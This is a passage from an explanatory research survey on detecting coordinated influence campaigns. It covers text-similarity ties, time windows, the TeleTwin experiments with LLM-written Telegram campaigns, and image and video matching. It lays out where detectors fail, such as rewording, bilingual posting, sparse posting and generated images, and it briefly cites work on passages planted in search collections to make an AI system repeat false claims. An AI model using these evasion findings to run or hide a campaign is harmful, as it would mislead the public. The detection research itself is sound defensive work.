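Here *w* is the strength of the tie, *c* is the number of matching pairs of posts, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two channels' post counts. If both channels have the same number of posts, *w* is *c* divided by that number.

The table shows an invented case with three pairs of channels over one day.

| Pair | Posts per channel | Matches | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two campaign channels | 14 | 4 | 0.29 |
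| Two news channels | 200 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Two quiet campaign channels | 11 | 1 | 0.09 |

Dividing the number of matching posts by the total number of posts ranks the campaign channels above the news channels. The news channels have more than seven times as many matches as the busier campaign channels, but two outlets that each publish 200 posts about the same day's news will often report the same thing. Those campaign channels have only 14 posts each, and more than a quarter of those posts match.

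It doesn't help with the quiet pair. Each channel publishes ten ordinary posts and one campaign post. The ordinary posts match nothing, so *w* is only 1/11 even if the two campaign posts match perfectly. The news channels score higher without running a campaign, so an investigator who starts at the top of the list will reach them first.

Watching for longer doesn't raise the quiet pair's score either. After two weeks they would have 14 matches and 154 posts each, so their score would still be 0.09. Fourteen matches are harder to explain as coincidence than one, but the score is the same because the formula measures only the rate.

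*TeleTwin* then scores each channel by adding up its five strongest ties. If the quiet campaign had ten channels, all tied this way, each would score about 0.45. A news channel with five equally similar competitors would score 0.75, but one with a single competitor would score only 0.15. Whether the quiet campaign stands out therefore depends partly on how many news channels in the data resemble each other.

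### Choosing the cut-offs

A high similarity cut-off misses paraphrases, while a low one links people who are just discussing the same subject. The cut-off also affects the tie formula, because *c* counts matching pairs of posts. If the cut-off is low enough for each of the busier campaign's four posts on one channel to match all four on the other, *c* rises from 4 to 16 and *w* from 0.29 to 1.14. The news channels' matches would also increase.

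Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers usually choose these cut-offs arbitrarily. They add that a value that works for one dataset or type of trace may not suit another. Gerard and colleagues, by contrast, tested several cut-offs when they built their dataset. They had two people judge whether posts in the same group told the same story, and got the best results at a cosine of 0.90.

Researchers also have to decide which links between accounts to keep. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% or 1% in several of their case studies. This reduces false positives but loses weakly connected members of a campaign. Keeping a fixed percentage also leaves some links even if the data contains no campaign. In some later studies, researchers instead used a statistical test to keep only links that were unlikely to have arisen by chance.

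Comparing campaign accounts with organic ones can reverse a finding of coordination. Wang and colleagues had reported that thirteen states were coordinating their influence operations with each other. When Pantè and colleagues later added up the hashtags, links and other traces that different states' accounts had in common, Russia, China and Iran did seem to be working together. They then measured the same similarities among organic accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. In 197 tests across pairs of states and types of trace, they found no statistically significant sign of coordination when they compared the states' accounts with the organic ones.

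Most methods also require matching posts to appear within a certain time of each other. The studies that Mannocci and colleagues surveyed used time windows ranging from one second to 11 days. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested windows from ten seconds to one day on 14 known campaigns. They linked accounts that had reposted the same post within the window, then looked for groups in which most members belonged to the campaign.

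With short windows, these groups contained very few outsiders, but some campaigns rarely produced such groups. Hardly any of the short windows contained one in the Armenian campaign and one of the two Venezuelan campaigns, while more than 80% did in two other campaigns. Longer windows caught slower campaigns but also drew in organic users who had reposted the same thing. The best window therefore depends on how fast the campaign works, which investigators usually don't know beforehand. Panayiotou and colleagues tested only reposts, so the figures may differ for matching text.

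Windows with fixed edges can also separate posts that belong together. If each window starts on the hour, posts at 11:59 and 12:01 fall into different windows. Overlapping windows solve this but require more computation. Panayiotou and colleagues found that overlapping the windows made little difference to precision or recall, possibly because their method already combined neighbouring windows.

### A score that combines several measures

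Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried to make up for the weaknesses of individual measures by combining four of them. They applied the resulting score to about 353,000 posts and comments from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities, covering six sets of events between 2023 and 2026:

score = 0.25 × (H + B + R − D)

- *H*, semantic sameness, is the average cosine between the embeddings of up to 800 of a source's posts.
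- *B*, burstiness, is (σ − μ) ÷ (σ + μ), where μ is the average gap between posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. It is close to −1 for perfectly regular posting and close to 1 for posting in sudden bursts.
- *R*, rhetorical repetition, is the average overlap between a source's 100 most common three-word phrases and those of each other source.
- *D*, lexical diversity, is the average share of different words in stretches of 500 words. The score subtracts it because the researchers expect organic writing to be more varied.

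For each set of events, they rescaled every measure so that the lowest source got 0 and the highest got 1, then added the measures up. Intel Slava, a pro-Russian channel, came first in four of the six sets.

The score was not checked against known campaigns. There were no labels showing which sources were coordinated, so precision and recall could not be calculated. Instead, the score was judged by whether its rankings made sense and stayed similar from one set of events to another. This is weak evidence, because a channel's language and style also stay the same across events.

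Of the Telegram channels, Rybar had the highest semantic sameness for most events but the lowest overall score for all six. Its Russian phrases could not match the other channels' English ones, which kept *R* close to zero. Russian words also change their endings more than English words do, which raised *D*. Antonakaki and Ioannidis take this as evidence that no single measure is enough. It also means that a campaign could lower its score by posting in two languages.

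Another problem with the rescaling is that some source always gets the top value on each measure, even if nobody is coordinating. During diplomacy over Ukraine in Trump's second term, the highest score went to a channel that translates reports from the front line, largely because it posted in bursts, as news channels tend to do when news breaks.

If a language model reworded a campaign's posts, *R* would probably fall and *D* might rise, and both changes would lower the score. *H* should change less, because the posts would still make the same point.

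## Testing text matching on campaigns written by a language model

Researchers need AI-written campaigns whose members are known to test whether text matching still works when a model writes the posts. Real platforms supply very few, and a detector tested on removed accounts can score well just by finding accounts the platform had already caught. Telegram moderates little and publishes no lists of removals.

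Despoina Antonakaki and Sotiris Ioannidis got around this in *TeleTwin* by generating campaigns themselves and adding them to a copy of real Telegram data, so they knew which channels a detector should find. They never posted any of the material on Telegram. They ran a second set of tests in a simulation of Telegram, where a language model wrote most of the background posts as well.

### Invented campaigns among real channels

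The real data consisted of 1.07 million messages posted in 195 public channels from March to August 2025. A channel is a feed that its owner broadcasts to subscribers. About a fifth of the messages concerned Gaza or Iran. The researchers found most of the channels by following forwarded messages, starting from six channels they had already studied. This turned up mainly pro-Russian and "alternative geopolitics" channels, so they also searched for Israeli, Palestinian, Iranian and Western ones. The data cover only English and Russian.

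Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, and Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, wrote their posts. Every channel imitated the style of a real one and, as cover, published ten ordinary posts a day about that day's headlines. It also published four campaign posts a day in 18 of the campaigns and one a day in the other two.

All the claims were fictional. Some named invented organisations, such as a relief group that was supposedly diverting aid convoys. Others were vague, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. Vague claims contain no rare name that could help identify the posts.

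The campaigns used four kinds of wording:

- **Copied:** every channel posted the same text.
- **Reworded:** the model paraphrased the text for each channel.
- **Cross-lingual:** the model paraphrased the text, with half the channels posting in English and half in Russian.
- **Persona:** each channel restated the claim in the voice it was imitating.

Some campaigns published all their posts within five minutes, and others spread them over six hours. Some included a link. Most ran in a calm two-week period in July 2025, but three ran during the first two weeks of the war between Israel and Iran that June, when the real channels were posting most. The researchers tested 20 combinations and generated each three times, with new text and different channels to imitate. The results are averages over the three versions.

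They then scored every channel with each of five detectors. Two looked for identical text or identical links posted within an hour. A third looked for channels that posted in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity would predict. The last two looked for posts within six hours of each other that had similar wording (measured by TF-IDF) or similar meaning (measured by multilingual embeddings). The detectors that matched posts adjusted their scores for how much each channel published.

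### What each detector found

The table gives the AUC of each detector on eight of the campaigns. All eight had ten channels, and they published four campaign posts a day unless the row gives a different rate.

| Campaign | Identical text | Links | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
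| Reworded, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Cross-lingual, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, vague claim | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Persona, over six hours, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

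Identical-text matching ranked every copied campaign perfectly, but its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel had its own version of the message. Link matching was perfect when the posts carried a shared link and no better than guessing when they didn't. Timing had an AUC of at least 0.95 on campaigns that posted within five minutes, and between 0.42 and 0.54 on campaigns that took six hours.

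Some of these figures are below 0.5, so campaign channels tended to score lower than organic ones. A likely reason is that real news channels sometimes publish the same agency text, whereas reworded campaign posts hardly ever match exactly.

Matching by wording got worse more gradually. It did reasonably well on reworded claims about a named organisation, because the name stayed the same. It did worse on vague claims, on busy days and on small campaigns. Its AUC on a reworded campaign fell from 0.88 with ten channels to 0.63 with five. *TeleTwin*'s scoring probably contributed to this fall, because it sums each channel's five strongest ties, and a channel in a five-member campaign has only four partners.

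With vague claims and four posts a day, the detector scored 0.92 on persona posts and 0.74 on ordinary paraphrases, even though persona campaigns should have been the hardest to catch by wording. This may be because the model failed to restate the claim in 3–6% of the persona posts and the channel published the original text instead, so a few posts were exact copies.

Matching by meaning scored 1.00 on all 18 campaigns that published four posts a day. When the researchers selected as many top-scoring channels as the campaign had members, at least 87% of those selected belonged to the campaign. Posting in one language or two made no difference. This is strong evidence that rewording alone does not remove the signal, because matching by meaning easily found the same posts that identical-text matching missed.

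The two campaigns with one post a day were much harder to find. Their AUC was still 0.94 for reworded posts and 0.87 for persona posts, but only 10% and 3% of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign. The lower posting rate was the cause, since campaigns with the same kind of vague claim and four posts a day scored 1.00. Posting less also limits the campaign, because ten channels then publish ten campaign posts a day instead of forty.

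### A high AUC with a useless top ten

Even at an AUC of 0.94, the average campaign channel scores below about 12 of the 195 organic channels (6%). If the same 12 organic channels outrank the whole campaign, the top ten contains no campaign channels. At an AUC of 0.87, the average campaign channel scores below about 25 organic channels.

Across three versions of each campaign, campaign channels took three of the 30 top-ten places for the reworded campaign and one of 30 for the persona campaign. Ten channels picked at random from the 205 would include half a campaign channel on average, slightly more than the persona campaign's average of a third. Three versions are too few to show that the detector's top ten was worse than a random pick for the persona campaign, but it was clearly no better.

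The scores of real channels help explain this. If a quiet campaign channel publishes eleven posts a day and only one matches each of its partners' posts, its score is about 0.45. In a week of real data with no campaign, a tenth of the 195 channels that the researchers measured, or about 20, scored 0.44 or more. Roughly that many channels outranked the campaign.

The ranking can shorten an analyst's search, but only if the analyst reads well past the top ten channels. To catch eight of the ten persona channels, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the organic ones, or about 32. An analyst who checked all 40 flagged channels would find those eight, compared with about two in 40 channels picked at random.

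### Counting false alarms on a larger platform

On a real platform, campaign accounts are much rarer than ten in 205. At the cut-off that catches 80% of campaign channels, matching by meaning wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of organic channels for campaigns with four posts a day, and 16.6% for the quiet persona campaign. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical platform with 99,900 organic accounts and 100 campaign accounts.

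| False-positive rate | Campaign accounts flagged | Organic accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (four posts a day) | 80 | 300 | 21% |
| 16.6% (one post a day, persona) | 80 | 16,583 | 0.5% |

Even for the louder campaign, about four in five of the 380 flagged accounts are organic. At ten minutes per account, one person could check them all in about eight working days, which is feasible for a platform that wants to find a foreign operation. Checking the 16,663 accounts flagged for the quiet campaign would take that person more than a year.

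The 0.3% false positive rate is uncertain because it rests on very few errors. It equals less than one of the 195 channels, so it must be an average over the three versions, in which the detector wrongly flagged perhaps two channels in total. The true rate could easily be several times higher or close to zero. Precision on the invented platform would be 44% at a rate of 0.1% and 7% at a rate of 1%.

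The rates may also change with the size of the platform. Among 100,000 accounts, there are far more likely to be five that publish almost the same things as a news aggregator, which would raise its score. But the researchers selected channels that followed the same conflict, so these channels probably had more in common than random accounts would. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

A platform can lower its error rate by combining content with other evidence. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Tan and Liu, 2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.05% for a system that finds networks of accounts posting AI-made spam on video platforms. The system combines a classifier for synthetic content with evidence that accounts are related. At that rate, the invented platform would wrongly flag fewer than 50 accounts. If the system also caught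 80 campaign accounts, more than 60% of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign. But Liu and colleagues tested the system on 16,250 channels a week that were already candidates for review, and spam may be easier to tell from ordinary posts than political persuasion is.

### Which organic channels get flagged

The false alarms did not fall evenly. For the quiet persona campaign, matching by meaning wrongly flagged:

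- 30% of alternative-geopolitics channels
- 29% of channels that compile public footage and reports about the war, known as OSINT (open-source intelligence) aggregators
- 27% of channels aligned with Iran
- 16% of pro-Russian channels
- 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels
- none of the Israeli channels

Matching by wording produced a different pattern. In the campaigns set during the war, it flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 56% of OSINT aggregators, but only 8% of Palestinian and Arab channels. These percentages should be read as rough, because some of the groups are tiny (five of the eight Israeli channels were flagged) and the researchers assigned the political labels themselves from descriptions and sample posts.

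The Israeli channels went from the least flagged group to the most flagged when the detector and the campaign changed, so the method doesn't seem to favour one side consistently. According to the researchers, the detectors flag groups whose channels already publish similar material, such as aggregators that relay the same news agencies and state-aligned outlets that repeat each other.

Some of these false alarms may be correct. The researchers knew which channels they had invented, but they did not know for certain whether any of the 195 real ones were coordinated, so they treated them all as organic. If two state-aligned outlets secretly worked from the same script, flagging them would still count as a false alarm.

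Openly organised groups are another likely source of errors, because activists also repeat a message on purpose. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) says that nobody had yet reported an automatic method that could distinguish their coordination from the inauthentic kind. Similarity in wording or meaning can't distinguish them either. A platform that suspended accounts on this evidence alone could silence part of one political community but not its opponents. The researchers recommend measuring errors separately for each community and having people review the results.

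### When a model also writes the background

In the second set of tests, the campaign's posts were mixed with other AI-written posts. The simulation included 100 AI agents, each based on a real channel's description, sample posts and posting habits. It also replayed the real messages of 20 state-run channels, so that news reached the agents at the right time. Each simulated hour, active agents read up to 12 recent messages and then wrote new posts or forwarded what they had read. Qwen2.5-72B wrote for all the agents and the campaign.

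None of the five detectors could pick out the campaign. Matching by meaning, which had scored 1.00 on the same kind of campaign among real channels, scored between 0.57 and 0.61 in six one-week runs. When set to catch 80% of the campaign channels, it also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 organic ones. Matching by wording scored 0.60 and 0.63 in the two runs of the simplest campaign, and the other three detectors did no better than guessing.

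The simulation's background posts were too similar to each other. With no campaign present, the median simulated channel had a meaning-based score of 6.1, about 40 times the median of 0.14 for the corresponding real channels. The background as a whole therefore already resembled a coordinated campaign.

The campaign was also harder to find because its channels published an average of 45.5 cover posts a day in the simulation, up from ten in the earlier tests. Campaign posts fell from 29% of their output to 8%, about the same share as in the quiet campaigns. But detection of the quiet campaigns still reached an AUC of at least 0.87 among real channels, so the extra cover posts alone can't explain the fall to about 0.6.

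It's harder to say how much of the similarity comes from using a language model. The agents had little to write about besides the same few headlines, while a real channel also has its own sources, readers and interests. In the first weeks of June, 55% of the simulated posts were about Gaza or Iran, compared with 38% of the real ones. Telling the model what share of a channel's posts were usually about the conflict didn't correct this.

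Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at this problem outside social media in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which re-examined a claim that language models give nearly the same answers to open-ended questions. The original study had counted two answers as convergent if their similarity was above 0.8, and had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas passed this cut-off simply because both answers responded to the same prompt. Same-prompt pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt did not explain all of their similarity.

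Agents that read the same headlines and receive similar instructions may look alike for much the same reason. Unlike the original study, the simulation has a real comparison group, but the real channels weren't limited to commenting on a short feed. The factor of 40 reflects both the habits of one model and the design of the simulation. Using several models might not fix the problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three developers for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

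Evidence from a real platform partly suggests the opposite. Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, looks like Reddit, but its users are AI agents that different people have set up with their own models and instructions. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared about 74,000 Moltbook posts and comments with 190,000 from similar Reddit communities. A classifier correctly identified which of five communities a text came from 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit, so Moltbook's communities seemed more alike.

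Much of that similarity came from agents that posted in several communities. When the researchers kept only agents that posted in a single community, the classifier was right 80.2% of the time on Moltbook and 73.5% on Reddit. Another classifier identified individual agents more easily than people, picking the right author out of 50 for 89.6% of texts on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. A background written by many differently configured agents may therefore be more varied than one written by a single model in a simulation.

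Goyal and colleagues measured vocabulary and style, though, and didn't run a coordination detector. Two agents with recognisable voices can still make the same point about the same headline. AI agents can also be very repetitive. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), about 16% of the post embeddings were exact duplicates, mostly because agents filled in templates.

How soon this affects ordinary platforms depends on how much of their content AI writes. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn. In the paper's own data, politics made up 1.6% of posts by the fifth of authors who used AI most, compared with 5.9% for the fifth who used it least. The political posts that a campaign would hide among may therefore be changing more slowly than other posts.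 On Reddit, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that a measure of machine authorship barely changed between 2021–22 and 2024–25, although the measure is unreliable for comments.

### Organic channels that repeat the campaign's claims

The simulation also showed a campaign's claims spreading. In some runs, the researchers added each campaign channel to the feeds of five organic agents. These agents rarely forwarded the campaign's posts, but some wrote their own posts making the same claim within a day. This happened 24 to 50 times per run and involved 10 to 15 organic channels. In runs where no organic agent could see the campaign, none repeated its claims, so exposure was almost certainly the cause.

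A detector that compares meaning cannot distinguish channels that repeat a campaign's claims from the campaign itself. In each run with reworded posts, it flagged 11 of the 15 such channels. The researchers conclude that the channels a campaign influences are among those most likely to be mistaken for its members.

This is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. The detector flagged 73% of the organic channels that had repeated something and 51% of those that had not, and the smaller group had only 15 channels. The same test among real channels, where the detector makes fewer errors, would be much more informative. The agents may also be more easily influenced than human editors, because they know little beyond a few sample posts and the last six hours of their feeds.

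The problem matters most when a campaign succeeds. As real people adopt its message, more organic posts match it, and a growing share of the flagged accounts belong to people it has persuaded. The researchers suggest looking at account history, changes in the network over time and who influenced whom.

### How far the results reach

No independent team appears to have repeated these tests, so the results come from one pair of researchers, one platform and one campaign-writing model, Qwen2.5-72B. That model dates from 2024, and current models write considerably better. A newer model might produce more varied personas, which would probably hurt matching by wording most. It's less clear how much matching by meaning would suffer, because the posts would still have to make the campaign's claim.

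The cover posts may have made the campaigns easier to catch. The same model wrote them all from the same day's headlines, mostly from Russian state outlets, so the invented channels could have resembled each other even without the campaign posts. This resemblance can't explain most of the success on louder campaigns, because the quiet campaigns had the same kind of cover posts and their channels rarely reached the top ten. But it may have raised their AUC somewhat.

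The embedding model is small, and a better one might separate posts that make the same claim from posts that merely discuss the same event, which would lower the scores of some organic channels. It wouldn't help with aggregators that publish the same reports, or with campaigns that publish few matching posts.

A related result suggests modest expectations for text matching. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) is about passages that an attacker plants in a search collection so that an AI system will repeat a false claim. Seven embedding models separated planted passages from ordinary ones with AUCs between 0.657 and 0.740. The choice of model made some difference, but none came close to separating the two reliably. These numbers don't carry over to social media because the task is too different, and the paper presents them as specific to its test.

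Telegram channels also suit this method better than many other accounts because they publish often and in public, and their posts are long enough to compare. An account on X that mostly writes short replies gives a detector much less text. The tests included no Arabic, Hebrew or Persian, although much of the discussion of these wars takes place in those languages. An embedding model that handles English and Russian well could do worse on these three languages.

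Real operators also differ from the invented ones. The campaign channels had only two weeks of history, while a real operation may use accounts that are years old. The invented operators also followed a fixed plan and didn't respond to detection. Some real campaigns don't reword their messages. The coordinated accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues studied on X posted the same wording, so the simplest detector is still worth running even though a language model can defeat it.

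The researchers have released their detector code, labels and message identifiers, but they withhold the campaign posts and share the post-generating program only on request. Another team could therefore check the scoring or test new detectors with its own campaigns. The most useful replication would use several language models to write the posts, several embedding models, and more campaigns that post once a day, since only two of the 20 campaigns posted at that rate.

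*Amplification to Synthesis* does not provide confirmation from real data. Cho and Yoon compared posts by Russian trolls during a 2016 presidential debate with posts about a 2024 debate. Within groups of posts on the same subject, the average word overlap fell from 0.99 to 0.27, which they consider consistent with generative AI. But the matching posts from 2016 were mostly retweets, which are identical by definition, and the 2024 posts came from a general collection of election tweets rather than a known campaign.

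One group of 1,372 posts from 2024 was about Taylor Swift endorsing Kamala Harris. The posts were close in meaning but had an average word overlap of only 0.20. A reworded campaign would produce this pattern, but so would thousands of people reacting to the same news in their own words.

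## Comparing the images and videos that accounts share

Campaigns also post pictures and videos, which can link accounts whose captions have nothing in common. If the accounts in the invented campaign against the tram all posted the same photo of an empty shop, a detector could link them by matching the copies. But if each account posted its own photo of a different empty shop, the detector would have to recognise that the pictures share a theme.

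### Recognising copies of a picture

Platforms find copies of an image with perceptual hashes, which are short codes based on what the image looks like. Altered copies get the same code or a very similar one. Web addresses are little help because, as Pacheco and colleagues point out, Twitter gave an image a new address each time someone posted it. Comparing files byte by byte also works poorly, since saving a picture at a different size or quality changes most of the file. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a platform stores the hashes of reference images, such as pictures it has already removed, and checks whether the hash of a new upload is close enough to any of them. Researchers looking for coordinated accounts can compare uploads with each other in the same way.

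*MONET* (2026), which introduces a large image dataset, explains a common perceptual hash that its team used to remove duplicates:

1. The program converts the image to shades of grey and shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. It describes the small image as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail.
3. It keeps 64 of the broadest patterns and writes a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on whether its strength is above or below the median.

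The distance between two hashes is the number of positions, out of 64, in which they differ. In *MONET*'s data, images two bits apart were copies that differed only in compression or a few pixels, while images four bits apart included copies with slightly different resolution or colour. A small crop or a change in brightness leaves the image's broad patterns mostly intact, so the hash still matches, but a large crop changes the hash too much. Allowing a greater distance catches more altered copies but also starts to match unrelated pictures with a similar layout, because 64 bits record little more than where the light and dark areas are.

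Hashes based on neural networks can tolerate more editing. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) uses DINOv2, a network trained to produce nearly the same features for an image after cropping, blurring or changes in colour. The method converts these features into bits and treats two images as the same if enough bits match.

Pacheco and colleagues used a simpler code when they applied their linking method to tweets about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. They took 31,772 tweets with images, leaving out retweets, and recorded how much of each image fell into each of 128 levels of red, 128 of green and 128 of blue. They treated images with the same 384 numbers as the same picture. For each pair of accounts, they divided the number of pictures both had posted by the number of distinct pictures either had posted, and kept the strongest 1% of links.

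This produced three main clusters totaling 315 accounts. One posted pro-protest images with English text, and the other two posted anti-protest images with Chinese text. In the pro-protest cluster, the same picture appeared under 59 different addresses, with small variations in brightness and cropping.

The accounts shared pictures much more consistently than the other accounts in the data, but the study didn't establish whether anyone was hiding who ran them. Supporters of a protest also share the same posters, and this similarity measure gave a popular poster as much weight as an obscure one.

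Shared images don't always link accounts. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, analysed 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from October to December 2023. To find copied images, they computed embeddings with BLIP-2, a model that relates images to text, and matched pairs whose embeddings were very close. They checked this method on 618 pairs they had labelled by hand. At their chosen cut-off, 98% of the matched pairs were copies or near-copies, but the method found only 48% of all such pairs.

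Elmas and colleagues then kept only the strongest links between accounts, and none of these were based on images. All 11 groups they found, with 541 accounts in total, were linked by retweeting the same people or copying the same text. Coordinated accounts may still have shared images, because the method missed half the copied images and the filter removed all but about one link in 100,000.

### Grouping pictures by theme

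Researchers find themes by computing an embedding for each image and grouping embeddings that are close together, commonly with K-means clustering. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the program picks one starting centre for each. It assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its images, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. A person then looks at examples from each group and names the group, for example "screenshots of tweets".

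Chang (2022), in *Mapping Visual Themes among Authentic and Coordinated Memes*, used this method to compare 26,000 memes from the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm, with 26,000 from a Reddit meme forum. Chang produced the embeddings with DeepCluster, which groups the images, trains a neural network to predict each image's group, and uses what the network has learned to group them again. The training used no labels showing which memes came from the troll farm. DeepCluster represented each meme as a list of 4,096 numbers, and Chang then used K-means to sort the memes into 100 themes.

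The troll farm and Reddit users shared many of their themes but used them in different proportions. The troll farm posted more public figures, quotes, slogans and screenshots, and more images related to the military or gender. Reddit users posted more comics, pets, superheroes and film scenes. They also often put new text into well-known meme formats. Free tools exist for this, but the troll farm seems not to have used them much. The theme most skewed towards the troll farm contained no Reddit memes, but it made up only about 1% of the troll farm's output.

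Chang also trained a logistic regression on 70% of the embeddings and tested it on the rest. It classified 84% of the memes correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and had an AUC of 0.91. This is good for a simple classifier that uses only the picture. But it wrongly flagged about 16% of the Reddit memes, so if one meme in a hundred came from a campaign, only about 5% of the memes it flagged would be campaign memes.

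The comparison group also made the task easier. People go to a meme forum for jokes, and the troll farm posted a lot about politics, so the classifier may have partly learned to separate politics from jokes.

Elmas and colleagues had a more suitable comparison, because everyone in their data was tweeting about the same war. They used K-means to sort the images into 100 themes, then compared each coordinated group's mix of themes with the mix for all users. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

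KL = sum over all themes of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the theme's share of the group's images and *q* is its share of everyone's images. If a theme makes up 30% of the group's images and 3% of everyone's, it contributes 0.3 × ln 10, or about 0.69. The table gives an invented example with only four themes.

| Theme | Group (*p*) | All users (*q*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 30% | 3% | 0.69 |
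| Protests | 50% | 42% | 0.09 |
| Maps | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Leaders | 19% | 54.9% | −0.20 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |

The group uses both screenshots and maps ten times as often as other users do, but screenshots contribute thirty times as much to the measure as maps because the group posts far more of them. Themes therefore contribute most when they are common within the group and much rarer among other users. A theme that the group uses less than other users do, such as leaders, makes a negative contribution, though the total is never below zero.

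Small groups can score high by chance. Suppose there are 100 equally common themes and a group posts ten images chosen at random. The images can cover at most ten themes, so the divergence would be at least ln 10, or 2.3, which is nearly four times the total in the table. A high score therefore means little unless the group has posted many images. Elmas and colleagues used the themes only to describe the groups, not to test for coordination.

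The groups tended to share different kinds of images. The largest, which mainly retweeted accounts associated with Iran's Supreme Leader, favoured screenshots of text, political cartoons and pictures of destruction. A group that retweeted an Indonesian news aggregator posted maps, territorial claims and portraits of leaders. But politicians, explosions and ruins, text graphics, and protests recurred across groups. One group that used pictures of conflict and protest was copying a ceasefire appeal that a Quaker lobbying organisation had openly published. Its images were typical of the subject and were not a sign of deception.

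These groups had been identified from retweets and copied text before the team looked at their themes, so the study doesn't show whether they could have been found from visual themes alone.

### What changes when a model makes the pictures

*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) argues that operators can increasingly use AI models to make new pictures instead of reusing existing ones. If every account posts a newly generated image, a perceptual hash has no copies to match. This could affect many campaigns, since the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports that AI-generated images and videos have become the norm in foreign information manipulation.

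Theme matching should be less affected by AI generation. An operator who wants people to think the tram is ruining local shops will still ask for pictures of empty shops, and if the requests are similar, the images may share a composition and style as well as a subject. Generated images could even be easier to group than real photos, which come from many cameras and places.

An informal experiment gives this idea some support. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (Gilbert) describes research on Operation Overload, a campaign aligned with the Russian government that impersonates news outlets. It reports that researchers from CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a London nonprofit, traced several of the campaign's images to Flux AI, a public image generator, including some that claimed to show migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. The researchers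 could make images that closely resembled the originals using simple prompts.

Similar prompts seem to produce images with a recognisable look, at least with one generator and one subject. But the researchers got the same look with no connection to the campaign, and ordinary users who share the campaign's views could too. A similar style therefore doesn't show that the same people made the images.

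Operators with image generators also don't have to make a new image for every account. Whether file matching still works depends on how they use the tools, and several networks that used AI have continued to post copies.

### Coordinated accounts on TikTok

In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) examined about 793,000 videos related to the US election that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024. They connected accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, linked to the same websites or posted within minutes of each other. Then they watched the videos to see what the connected accounts had in common.

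In August, the hashtags revealed 68 accounts promoting one presidential candidate. All their videos carried the same watermark in the top-left corner, and many were exact copies with the same sound. Others combined the same pictures with slightly different audio, or the same audio with different pictures.

More than a third of the videos had synthetic voices. Luceri and colleagues converted each soundtrack into a mel-spectrogram, which records how strong the sound is at each pitch over time, and ran a clustering program that didn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. It found nine clusters, each with its own type of synthetic voice. The researchers think the operators used several voice tools to avoid detection. If so, this gave them only some variety, because they kept reusing the same few voices.

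In September, the same method found a group of 68 accounts that posted split-screen videos. One side showed political material, usually debate footage, and the other showed unrelated footage, such as chocolate-making. The researchers suspect that the unrelated footage was meant to hide the repetition, but an unusual video format shared by many accounts is itself a repeated visual theme.

Another September cluster posted still images with political text that AI voices read aloud. In all these cases, the operators seem to have used AI to produce videos quickly, not to make each one different.

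Comparing what people said in the videos was much less useful. The team transcribed the speech and linked accounts whose transcripts had similar embeddings, but this connected far too many people even with strict cut-offs, because ordinary users posted the same clips from campaign speeches and news programmes, including footage of Beyoncé at a Kamala Harris event. Perceptual hashing would probably have the same problem, since these clips share pictures as well as words.

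The study has no ground truth, so nobody knows what share of the coordinated accounts it found. It discovered accounts through their hashtags, links and timing, then used the identical videos as further evidence, so it didn't test image matching as a way to discover them. If another network varied all of these things, the study would have missed it.

### Operation Overload's pictures

Operation Overload makes new content much faster than it used to. Gilbert reports that CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted 230 unique pieces from July 2023 to June 2024, then 587 in about eight months up to May 2025. The monthly average rose from about 19 pieces to about 73, and the number of videos rose from 150 to 367. The researchers say AI tools helped make most of the newer pieces.

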